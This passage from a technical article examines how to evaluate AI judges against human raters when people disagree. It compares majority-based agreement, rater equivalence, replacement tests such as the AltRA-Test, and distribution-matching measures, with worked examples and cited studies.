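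| Another human panel of the same size | 54.4% | 56.7% | 62.9% |

With three raters, a judge that matches the majority target perfectly appears to be wrong on more than a third of the items. The 20-point gap between it and a clearly worse judge shrinks to about 6 points, which a test with few items could easily miss. Rating more items would make both scores more precise, but only adding raters per item would raise the score a perfect judge can get.

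Real test sets mix easy and contested items. If half the items are unanimous and half split 60/40, the ceiling with three raters is 82.4%. A long-run score of 90% on that set would be suspicious, since the judge could only reach it by learning something about those particular raters.

### What happens when evaluators drop ties

Some panels produce no majority, and evaluators often drop those items. In the Federal Reserve study, the three human raters gave three different labels to 10 of 250 events. On the other 240, the models' majority matched the human majority 78.8% of the time, or 81% after the researchers reweighted the sample to reflect the full dataset. Cohen's kappa was 0.68. Baretti and colleagues say that requiring a human majority "selects for the easier cases, mechanically inflating accuracy".

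They therefore also compared each model with each rater, without requiring a majority. Agreement ranged from about 63% to 75% and averaged 69%, while pairs of human raters agreed on 67% to 68% of events. They conclude that the headline figure of 81% holds despite the concern about selection. But 81% is well above any model's agreement with any individual rater, so the comparison supports only the claim that a model agrees with a person about as often as another person does.

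The ten dropped events explain only a little of the difference. When three raters choose three different labels, any label the models choose will match exactly one of them, so each of these events can be scored as a third of a point. Adding the ten events back this way lowers 78.8% only to 76.9%. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from comparing individuals instead of majorities, although the individual comparison also used a slightly smaller set of 225 events.

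Dropping ties can matter much more when judges compare two replies, because "about equally good" is then a possible verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), people and GPT-4 compared chatbot answers to the 80 questions in the MT-Bench benchmark. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The researchers asked GPT-4 about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie when its verdicts conflicted. Excluding ties therefore also excluded the pairs on which GPT-4's preference depended on their order.

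Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed part of the MT-Bench data in *Beyond correlation*, keeping the ties and using comparisons with at least three human ratings. For three pairs of chatbots, GPT-4 matched the most common human verdict 77%, 69% and 61% of the time, or about 70% over 126 comparisons. This is well below 85%, but the sample and the reference are also different, so ties may not account for the whole gap.

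Excluding ties also rewards a judge for calling a tie when it is unsure, since the comparison no longer counts toward its score. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares a GPT-4.1 judge with a method that scores answers by the pieces of information they contain. GPT-4.1 called ties on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It picked the same winner as people more often than the other method (2,298 times against 1,862), but it also picked the opposite winner more often (1,102 against 817). If we count only comparisons where both the judge and the people chose a winner, GPT-4.1 scores 67.6% and the other method, which called more ties, scores 69.5%.

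Counting a tie as agreement with any verdict is even worse. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) does this for two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which raises their agreement in one comparison from 30.5% to 86.5%.

### What majority labels hide

A majority label can also hide how many people would object to a judge's verdicts. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied this in an earlier generation of classifiers in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They took an "oracle" that always gives the majority label, and so scores perfectly on a standard test, and scored it against individual annotators' labels.

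They first removed an estimate of the annotators' slips, using people who had labelled the same item twice. If someone departs from his or her usual answer with probability f each time, two answers to a yes-or-no question differ with probability

r = 2f − 2f²

Among online comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 0.18. By the paper's formula, a 60/40 split in the raw labels then becomes roughly 65/35 in people's usual answers, so most of the minority remains after the correction.

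On the toxicity data, the oracle's ROC AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic item above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance level. The oracle's recall was only 0.49, so about half of the individual "toxic" verdicts were on comments that most annotators had not called toxic. On two tasks with clearer right answers, identifying objects in images and choosing the meaning of a word, the oracle's accuracy was still 91.1% and 99.7%, respectively. The correction for slips is rough. In a test on comments that annotators had labelled at least three times, it closed only about 27% of the gap between accuracy measured on single labels and accuracy measured on people's usual answers. But noise alone could explain the large contrast between the toxicity data and the other two tasks only if it were very uneven across tasks.

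It also matters whether the same people lose the vote every time. Suppose a fifth of raters belong to a group that reads a certain phrase as a threat, and nobody else does. A judge can match the majority on every comment with that phrase while always disagreeing with the group. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object to majority labels for this reason. Their system predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets developers choose the make-up of the jury. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of classification outcomes, although this doesn't show that the new outcomes were better.

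Disagreement among raters can also hide a judge's plain mistakes. Before scoring the judge, Elangovan and colleagues sorted items by how much the human raters agreed. The table shows their results for Claude 3 Sonnet on one part of MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with five human labels per item.

| Annotators who gave the most common label | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge's and people's majorities | Judge matches human majority |
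|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Overall, the judge seems to do as well as people. Its lead on the contested items means little, because sorting items by human agreement lowers the human scores on those items, and the judge is compared with the majority rather than with individuals. In the researchers' simulations, even a program that labels at random could appear to agree with people better than they agreed with each other if enough items were contested. The unanimous items are more informative. The judge contradicted all five annotators on 11% of them, and neither the small size of the panel nor a difference in values is likely to explain this.

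### Does a published rule need one verdict?

Defenders of the majority target can reply that a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that even a model that perfectly reproduces the spread of opinion still has to make one decision. A user whose comment is removed can argue that it did not break a published rule, but can't do much with the fact that 60% of raters disliked it. On this view, raters should apply the rule and set their own values aside, and the judge should predict what most trained raters would decide.

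This is a good reply because it changes the question the raters answer. If the platform adopts the rule before anyone sees the comment, raters can be right or wrong about whether the comment breaks it, and jury theorems need no other kind of correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a socially constructed standard is enough if it predates the decision. People who reject the rule can then campaign to change it without having to win the vote on each comment.

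But rules often fail to settle the cases people disagree about. Nakamura and colleagues greatly improved agreement with a fuller codebook in the one task where they tried it, but they argue that any codebook that is both usable and valid leaves some ambiguity that can't be removed. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement, and another in which the expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

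If trained raters split 60/40 over whether a comment breaks the rule, a panel of three will side with the minority 35% of the time. A fresh panel of three would overturn the first panel's decision 46% of the time, so an appeal to another panel of three is close to a coin toss. For users to be able to contest the rule in practice, the platform would have to give reasons that they can dispute, or use much larger panels on close cases. It would also need to keep the vote counts to show which cases were close.

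## What does it take to agree with a randomly drawn rater?

Under the random-rater target, a judge loses more by contradicting 90% of raters than by contradicting 60%. Resnick and colleagues defend this weighting on utilitarian grounds. When a platform removes a comment, some users are better off and others are worse off. If no verdict is correct for everybody, Resnick and colleagues follow Jeremy Bentham and equate a classifier's value with its average benefit to the population. That average is also the expected benefit to one person drawn at random, so they advise scoring the classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores.

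### When to use individual raters as the reference

Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against individual raters unless a task has both *objectivity* and *equanimity*. A task has objectivity if each item has a right answer, and equanimity if a mistake does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. In their radiology example, a tumour is either present or not, and missing it harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see. But the hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have. For the hospital, scoring against individual radiologists therefore makes sense even though the question has a right answer.

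If a task has both properties, the evaluator should compare the classifier with the truth, such as a biopsy result. Without access to the truth, no panel size is safe. Suppose the raters' labels are right on 90% of items, and a classifier matches those labels 90% of the time. The classifier may be right on every item, or on just 80% if it repeats all of the raters' mistakes and adds as many of its own. Resnick and colleagues think such tasks are uncommon, partly because obvious errors rarely do the same harm as borderline ones. That may be optimistic for chatbots. A wrong painkiller dose is just as dangerous when raters fail to notice it, although the evaluator can look up the right dose.

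The utility argument also treats every rating as a valid judgement, although crowd workers sometimes click at random or by mistake. Random clicks spread evenly over the options do little harm when an evaluator compares judges, because they pull every judge's agreement rate towards the same value without changing the ranking. Mistakes that favour one option do more harm, because they give an advantage to judges that choose that option more often.

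### How many raters is a judge worth?

An agreement rate of 71% may be excellent on one set of items and poor on another. Resnick and colleagues therefore compare classifiers with human panels of different sizes. They score the classifier and each panel's combined verdict against the same outside raters. The classifier's *rater equivalence* is the size of the smallest panel that scores at least as well as the classifier.

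Suppose 80% of raters accept each reply in one half of a test set, and 80% reject each reply in the other half. The table shows how often a panel's majority verdict agrees with another rater, if the panel breaks ties by tossing a coin.

| Panel | Agreement with one further rater |
|---|---|
| One rater | 0.680 |
| Two raters | 0.680 |
| Three raters | 0.738 |
| Five raters | 0.765 |
| The whole population | 0.800 |

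A judge that finds the population's majority on 85% of these replies agrees with a random rater 71% of the time. This is about halfway between the scores for panels of two and three raters, so the judge's rater equivalence is 2.5. It does as well as a panel that has three raters on half of the replies and two on the rest. A judge that always finds the majority agrees with a random rater 80% of the time. No finite panel reaches that score, so the judge's rater equivalence is infinite, even though it only has to identify the larger side.

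The evaluator starts with several human ratings for each item, and uses one randomly chosen rating as the reference and some of the others as the benchmark panel. The evaluator scores both the panel and the classifier against the reference, repeats this for up to 200 ways of dividing the ratings, and averages the scores. Doing this for each panel size gives a "power curve", and the rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the classifier's score.

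The method needs many ratings per item. With three ratings, the largest benchmark panel has two raters, so the evaluator can only report that a judge who beats that panel is worth "at least two". With few items, the estimate also tends to be too high, because power curves usually flatten as panels grow. A small upward error in the score can therefore add several raters to the estimate, more than an equal downward error would remove.

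A poor way of combining the panel's ratings makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose the judge reports probabilities, the evaluator uses the logarithmic score, and the panel's forecast is the share of its members who chose each verdict. If a one-member panel accepts a reply, its forecast gives acceptance a probability of 1, and its loss is infinite if the next rater rejects the reply. Larger panels have the same problem whenever they are unanimous, so any judge that always gives every verdict some probability would beat them all.

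Resnick and colleagues avoid this with a method that uses the other items to estimate how well one rating predicts the next. In the example, the forecast chance that the next rater will accept is 68% after one acceptance and 76% after two. They prove that correct forecasts produce the lowest rater equivalence under any proper scoring rule, so poor use of the panel's ratings can't inflate the judge's score. A judge that reports certainty in the majority verdict would now do worse than a forecast based on no raters, although its rater equivalence was infinite when the evaluator counted only agreement.

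### Leaving one rater out

A team that wants to stop paying for human ratings needs to decide whether an AI judge can replace its raters, as well as score the judge. The Alternative Annotator Test by Calderon and colleagues provides that decision. It requires at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items.

The evaluator sets one rater aside and looks at the remaining raters' verdicts on each item. The judge's alignment score is the share of them who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the excluded rater gets a score in the same way. For ratings on a numerical scale, the evaluator can use the size of the error instead. Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge scores at least as high as the excluded rater, and ρ_rater the share on which the rater scores at least as high as the judge. Ties count for both. The judge beats this rater if a paired t-test supports

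ρ_judge > ρ_rater − ε

The margin ε lets the judge do slightly worse than a person, because the judge is cheaper. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which compares several tests of this kind, gives ε as 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.

The evaluator repeats the comparison for every rater. More comparisons give the judge more chances to win by luck, and the comparisons depend on one another because they reuse the same ratings. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5% or less. The judge's *winning rate* is the share of raters it still beats after this correction, and the judge passes if that rate is at least one half. Calderon and colleagues compare judges with each other by averaging ρ_judge over the raters, because the winning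 rate ignores the size of each win.

The table applies the test to two judges, using the 80/20 replies and a panel of three. The first judge always gives the population's majority verdict. The second draws its verdict on each reply from the population's label distribution for that reply, so it behaves exactly like a random rater.

| | Always finds the majority | Imitates a random rater |
|---|---|---|
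| ρ_judge | 99% | 89% |
| ρ_rater | 87% | 89% |
| Chance of passing with 100 items and a 10-point margin | almost certain | about even |

A judge that perfectly imitates a human rater may well fail a test of whether it can replace one, because it only ties with people on average, and 100 items are barely enough to show that it is less than 10 points worse. A judge that always sides with the majority does not have this problem.

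Calderon and colleagues proved that always giving the most common verdict is the best strategy here too. When verdicts are categorical, a judge that does this ties with any rater who gives that verdict and beats any rater who gives a different one, because setting a dissenter aside removes a vote for their verdict.

The margin can also allow a judge that ignores the text to pass. Suppose all the raters accept 95 of 100 replies and reject the other five, which contain threats. A judge that accepts everything ties with each rater on 95 replies and loses on five. With crowd workers as raters, the five-point deficit is within the margin, and the t-test gives p = 0.012, which remains significant after the correction, so the judge passes even though it misses every threat. Calderon and colleagues propose modified versions of their test for imbalanced labels and for respecting minority opinions,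 and evaluators with test sets like this one should not rely on the basic version.

On nine of the ten datasets in the original experiments, at least one of six language models passed with some prompting technique. This supports the claim that models can sometimes replace people, but with four techniques per model, the researchers had up to 24 chances per dataset to find a judge that passed. The models were also from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

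### Blending into the panel

A judge can differ from people by agreeing with them more than another person would. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test for this with what they call a Statistical Turing Test. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for an all-human panel, then recalculate it with the judge replacing one person on every item that person rated. They repeat this for each member of the panel. If the judge rates like another person, alpha should hardly change.

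To measure the uncertainty, they draw many new sets of items from the original set with replacement (bootstrapping), using the same items for the human and mixed panels each time. They then run two one-sided tests, and the judge passes only if these show that alpha has neither fallen nor risen by more than a set margin.

The null hypothesis here is that the panels differ, so a small p-value is evidence in the judge's favor. The language model passed on MovieLens 100K, a set of film ratings, with p = 0.004. On PolitiFact, a set of fact-checking judgements, p was 0.155, so the data did not establish equivalence, but they did not show that people and the model rate differently either.

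The result depends on how much change in alpha counts as negligible. This margin is the difference in agreement between two separate groups of human raters, multiplied by a scaling factor. Omar and colleagues note that the original paper tries several factors but recommends none.

### Swapping one verdict per item

Both tests need the same people to rate many of the same items. Crowd workers often rate only a few, and some datasets don't record who gave which rating. Only nine of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected meet the requirements. Their AltRA-Test doesn't require the raters' identities.

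Each bootstrap round draws a new set of items from the original set with replacement. For each item, it draws three human ratings at random and replaces one of them with the judge's verdict. This gives an all-human panel with agreement R_h and a mixed panel with agreement R_m, both usually measured by Krippendorff's alpha. For panels of three, the default margin is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

The margin shrinks in proportion for larger panels, because replacing one rating in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three. The judge passes if R_m − R_h + ε is positive in at least about 95% of the rounds.

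In the 80/20 test set, R_h is 0.36, so the margin is 0.064. With enough items, a judge passes if it matches the population's majority on more than 72% of the replies, compared with 80% for a random rater.

The margin grows when people disagree more, whatever the reason. If a fifth of the human ratings in this test set were random clicks, R_h would drop to 0.23 and the margin would rise to 0.077. A judge that matched the majority on only 62% of the replies could then pass. Careless raters therefore make the test easier to pass, even though the judge has not improved.

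The adaptive margin fixes the problem of the 95 harmless replies and five threats. The human raters agree perfectly, so the margin is zero, and the judge that accepts everything fails because it lowers alpha. In the researchers' simulations, a judge that always gave the most common label passed only when human agreement was near zero, and even then in at most 32% of runs. A judge that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

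Other simulations gave every item a correct label and varied how often people and the judge missed it. With 200 items, judges that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate judges passed 88% of the time. At any given rate of wrongly accepted judges, the AltRA-Test accepted more of the good ones than either earlier test. These results are encouraging for tasks with right answers, but they do not show how the test handles disagreement over values, because every simulated item had a correct label.

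### Results for 201 pairs of judges and datasets

Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Each model rated only the kinds of material it could process, which made 201 pairs of judge and dataset. The judge passed in 71 pairs (35%) with a standard prompt that let it reason before answering, and in 95 pairs (47%) with at least one of up to five prompting techniques. The higher figure somewhat overstates the judges' performance, because a judge that gets several attempts has more chances to pass by luck.

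Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every text judge passed on CEBaB, where raters gave star ratings based on restaurant reviews (human alpha 0.72), and none passed on a dataset about the persuasiveness of arguments (human alpha 0.31). Yet all seven audio judges passed with their best prompts on SOMOS, a set of speech-quality ratings with a human alpha of only 0.05. We can learn little from a pass on SOMOS, because a judge that answers at random could often pass too.

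DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, has a human alpha of 0.20, the recommended minimum. With the standard prompt, ten of the eleven text judges lowered the panel's alpha to between 0.06 and 0.16. Four judges passed with their best prompts. Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open-weight model, raised alpha to 0.22, Gemini-3.1 Pro kept it at 0.20, and two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.19. The margin of 0.08 should allow a drop to 0.12, but Qwen3-14B failed at 0.16 because its result was too uncertain.

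The tests often give different results for the same judge, even when they are designed to answer nearly the same question. On nine datasets that suited both, the AltRA-Test and the older Alternative Annotator Test gave the same decision in 68 of 94 cases. They accepted similar numbers of judges overall, 44 and 42, but on a dataset about irony the AltRA-Test accepted nine judges and the Alternative Annotator Test accepted none. On DICES-350, the Alternative Annotator Test accepted more judges.

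| Test on DICES-350 | Judges that pass, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test | 9 |
| AltRA-Test | 4 |
| Statistical Turing Test, checking only for a fall in agreement | 3 |
| Statistical Turing Test, checking for a fall or a rise | 2 |

A developer could thus report that most of these judges can replace a human safety rater, or that few can, depending on the test. Omar and colleagues caution that the outcomes also depend on each test's settings, and there are no correct safety labels to show which test is right.

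### More reliable, or just less dissent?

In 49 of the 71 pairs that passed with the standard prompt, the judge raised the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues suggest that in such cases the judge may be a better choice than another person from the same pool. Whether it is better depends on what the human raters disagreed about.

In the 80/20 test set, adding a judge that always agrees with the majority raises alpha from 0.36 to 0.52. If the replies state drug doses and the 20% misread the packaging, alpha rises because the judge makes no mistakes. If the replies give frank advice on risky diets and the 20% hold different values, it rises only because the judge never takes the minority's side. The increase is the same in both cases, so no test based only on agreement can distinguish them.

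The researchers could check accuracy on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, where people and models name the object in a small image and the correct answers are known. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for image labels, but it doesn't extend to safety ratings, which have no similar answer key.

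In both of the 80/20 cases, the judge passes if it only has to be no worse than a person, but fails if it has to be indistinguishable from one. Omar and colleagues also offer an equivalence variant of the AltRA-Test, which requires the change in alpha to stay within the margin in either direction. The judge that always finds the majority changes alpha by 0.16, well over the margin of 0.064, so it would fail even if all the dissenters had misread the packaging. In simulations with right answers, switching to the equivalence rule cut the pass rate for judges more accurate than people from 98% to 3%.

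DICES-350 provides a real example of this conflict. Gemma-3-12B had the highest agreement of the four judges that passed the AltRA-Test. It also passed the Statistical Turing Test when the researchers checked only for a fall in agreement, but failed when they also checked for a rise (p = 0.08), because the data could not rule out that it agreed with people too well.

Equivalence is also hard to demonstrate. Omar and colleagues used a slightly wider margin to test simulated judges that were exactly as noisy as people. Only 7% passed with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. Failing on a typical validation set is therefore weak evidence that the judge differs from people.

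### When the same people always dissent

If the same people make up the 20% on every reply in the 80/20 test set, a judge can pass the AltRA-Test while disagreeing with them every time.

Omar and colleagues simulated this with ten raters split into two groups, from nine against one to five against five. Each group had its own correct labels. Judges that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when they were noisier than the human raters. Judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered, even if they represented its views more accurately than its own members did. A judge that mixed the two views in proportion to the groups' sizes did nearly as well as one that followed the larger group.

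An evaluator who knows which group each rater belongs to can run the same test within each group. The researchers did this on DICES-350, using 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Of the four judges that had passed with the whole pool, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

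The failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on each judge makes at least one narrow failure more likely. The Latinx group also had the highest internal agreement of the five racial groups, with an alpha of 0.25, so its margin was the smallest. Three judges failed in the same group, so it is worth collecting more ratings there, but the evidence for a real misalignment is modest.

Gemma-3-12B was the only judge to pass in all 13 groups, yet it failed the two-sided Statistical Turing Test, which complicates the use of an equivalence test to protect minority views. A judge can raise agreement in the whole pool and remain acceptable within each group, for instance by avoiding random slips that raters in every group make. The group-wise test more directly checks whether a judge ignores a particular group.

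### Which question to ask

Testing whether the judge is no worse than a person suits tasks where the team will keep one verdict per item and has reason to think most dissent is error. Repeat ratings and written explanations can help establish that the dissent is error. For example, a team that needs correct drug doses has no reason to reject a judge for being more reliable than its raters.

Equivalence is the better requirement when researchers want to study the variation in the ratings. For example, a researcher might want to know how often people disagree about chatbot replies. In the 80/20 test set, two random people disagree 32% of the time. If a judge that always gives the majority verdict replaces one of the three people on the panel, the average disagreement between pairs of panel members drops to 24%. If it replaces all three, the disagreement drops to zero. The judge would easily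 pass the AltRA-Test, but using it would make the researcher underestimate how often people disagree.

A judge that passes an equivalence test may still misrepresent the raters, because these tests measure only how much it agrees with people. On the reply that splits its raters 55/30/15, two random raters agree 41.5% of the time. A judge that says "acceptable" in 46% of its runs and "borderline" in the rest also agrees with a random rater 41.5% of the time, yet it never says "unacceptable" and says "borderline" nearly twice as often as people do. Correcting for chance over a full test set would change the exact mix, but different patterns of verdicts could still produce the same alpha. Omar and colleagues leave for future work a test that compares the distributions of judge and human verdicts on each item.

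## Can a judge reproduce the full spread of human verdicts?

Under the distribution target, the evaluator compares the judge's spread of verdicts with the population's, instead of only counting how often they agree. For the reply that splits its raters 55/30/15, the judge should report shares close to those.

### Getting shares out of a judge

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. From a single run, an evaluator can look up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the permitted verdicts and rescale them to add up to 1. But these probabilities describe what the model is likely to write, and nothing in ordinary training makes them match how people vote.

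Alternatively, the evaluator can run the judge many times with some randomness and count the verdicts. This works with any model, but ten runs can only give shares in steps of ten percentage points, and variation between runs may just be noise.

The evaluator can also ask the judge directly what percentage of people would call the reply acceptable. The judge then predicts other people's verdicts instead of giving its own, so it can answer 55% even if it treats the reply as clearly acceptable.

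Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared asking a model for percentages with running it repeatedly in 120 matched settings. Asking for percentages came closer to the human shares in 92.5% of the settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items that strongly divided people. The comparison was not quite even, because for the repeated runs the researchers asked for the *most likely* human label, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would give the majority's label every time. Repeated runs were usually better at predicting the majority label.

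If a dataset records who gave each rating, a judge can predict each rater's verdict separately, and the evaluator can add up the predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition of a competition on learning from disagreement, which used four datasets. Teams had to predict both the share of annotators who chose each label for an item and the labels that specific annotators gave. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), one of the teams, put rated examples into a language model's prompt and found that the model could predict individual annotators' labels effectively. Pooling these predictions gave shares competitive with those of other systems.

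Finally, several different models can each give one verdict, and the evaluator can count these as votes.

### What the distance measures miss

Instead of total variation distance, some papers report the Manhattan distance, which is twice as large. Another common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the human shares p to the judge's shares q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The KL divergence is the amount by which the judge's expected loss on the logarithmic score exceeds the lowest possible loss. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from the humans' and the judge's distributions to their midpoint. Unlike KL, it is the same in both directions and is never infinite (its maximum is 0.69 with natural logarithms).

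Researchers also compare entropies. The entropy of a set of shares, −Σ p_k log p_k, is 0 when everyone gives the same verdict and highest when all verdicts are equally common. The table compares four possible reports on the example reply with the human shares of 55/30/15, whose entropy is 0.97.

| Judge's report | Total variation | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Entropy of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
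| 70/30/0 | 0.15 | infinite | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 55/15/30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 15/30/55 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.45 | infinite | 0.19 | 0 |

Total variation gives 70/30/0 and 55/15/30 the same score, although the first puts the share who find the reply unacceptable at zero and the second puts it at twice the panel's share. KL separates them sharply, but it is very sensitive to small probabilities. A report of 70/29/1 has a KL of 0.28, and 70/29.9/0.1 has a KL of 0.62, so a high average may mostly reflect how close to zero a judge sets its smallest shares. None of these measures accounts for the order of the verdicts, so they penalize mistaking "acceptable" for "unacceptable" no more than mistaking it for "borderline", unless the shares happen to differ.

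Correlating entropies across many items shows whether a judge is more divided on the items that divide people more, but not whether it favors the same verdicts they do, since a 15/30/55 split has the same entropy as 55/30/15. Ni and colleagues use a similar correlation for yes-or-no labels, with the variance p(1 − p) in place of entropy, and point out that it can also hide how large the judge's errors are. If 40% and 50% of people say yes to two items and the judge reports 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect.

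A judge can also have a smaller average error than another judge but put the items in the wrong order. Suppose the true minority shares on two items are 33% and 40%. A judge that reports 40% and 33% is off by 7 points on average and reverses the order. A judge that reports 15% and 40% is off by 9 points on average but gets the order right. An evaluator who wants to flag the more contested items should prefer the second judge, while one who wants to know the size of the minority might prefer the first.

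### How accurate are the human shares?

The panel's shares are only estimates of the population's. If a share p of the population holds a view, the standard error of the panel's figure with n raters is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If 15% of people hold a view, the standard error of its estimated share is 0.16 with five raters and 0.036 with 100. With five raters, the error is larger than the share, and there is a 44% chance that nobody on the panel holds the view.

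A judge that reports the true 55/30/15 split therefore still appears wrong. Its expected total variation distance is 0.24 from a five-person panel and 0.05 from a panel of 100. A reported distance of 0.24 could come from a perfect judge or a poor one, depending on how many people rated each item.

For this reason, much of the research uses ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset with 100 human labels for each item. That many labels give a good estimate of the share of people who choose each answer. But the task has little to do with values, so a judge that does well on it may not predict how people divide over a chatbot's advice.

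In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) measured sampling noise by splitting the 100 annotators into two halves. On 3,113 items, the halves differed by an average total variation distance of 0.08. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted the share of annotators giving each verdict in August 2026 and was off by 0.23. A judge that knew the population's shares exactly would be off by roughly 0.06, because only the annotators' shares would be noisy. So sampling noise explains only a small part of this model's error. By a rough calculation from the same figures, its predictions were about as close to the population's shares as the verdicts of three randomly chosen people would be.

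### How well do models predict disagreement?

Ni and colleagues tested this on more subjective tasks. Their five datasets cover hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies, and whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotions. From each dataset they drew 1,000 random items and 200 contested items, on which at least two annotators dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the panel. All the models received the original annotation guidelines and were told to consider why people might disagree.

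When the prompt contained no rated examples, the average correlation between the models' predicted variance and the human variance on the random items ranged from 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.37 for hate speech. The models therefore had a limited ability to identify divisive items.

The study's main question was whether reasoning helps. It compared ordinary chat models, which developers tune with human preferences, with models in the DeepSeek-R1 series, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This behavior originally comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program can confirm its answer, for instance by checking that its code runs correctly. The researchers matched each reasoning model with a chat model built on the same base, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They also tested the chat models with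 and without an instruction to reason first.

The table gives the average error on the contested items when the models stated percentages. An error of 0.25 means the predicted share was off by 25 percentage points.

| Contested items | Chat model, no reasoning | Chat model, reasons first | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
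| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

All these errors are large for items of this kind. The minority always makes up at least a third of the panel, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.167. That program would be useless on an ordinary mix of items, but the comparison shows how often the models predicted near-agreement or leaned towards the wrong side when people were almost evenly split.

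The reasoning models beat the chat models on contested items in only 18% of the 50 matched settings, which include those with examples in the prompt. Making them reason for longer, by putting the word "Wait" in place of the marker that ends their reasoning, rarely helped. On random items, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in 62% of settings but were no better at identifying which items divide people. Their disadvantage is therefore well established only for contested items. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because chat models usually did better when they reasoned first.

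To look for an explanation, the researchers read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 focused on the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while DeepSeek-V3 considered people from different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on questions with a single correct answer encourages DeepSeek-R1's approach. That is plausible, but 40 cases are too few to establish it. Most of the reasoning models they tested were also distilled, meaning they were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and did not go through its reinforcement learning.

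Larger models did better overall, but size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of disagreement, and it helped least on contested items. Two small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best large models on all the emotion data. On random chatbot preferences, however, their predicted variance barely correlated with human variance (0.003 and 0.020). *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title and also proposes calibration methods to narrow the gap between human and model distributions.

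### Training a judge on the shares

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges to reproduce human shares through their token probabilities. For each item, the loss combines two terms:

α · KL(p‖q) − (1 − α) · log q_r

Here p is the panel's distribution of verdicts, q is the judge's, and q_r is the probability that the judge gives to the panel's most common verdict, r. The KL term trains the judge to match the panel's distribution. The researchers added the other term, cross-entropy, which is the usual loss for training on hard labels, to keep training stable. They got the best results with α at about 0.8.

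The cross-entropy term pushes the judge to overstate the majority. The combined loss is lowest when the judge reports α times the panel's shares plus (1 − α) times the hard label. On the example reply with α at 0.8, even a judge that minimised the loss perfectly would report 64/24/12 instead of 55/30/15.

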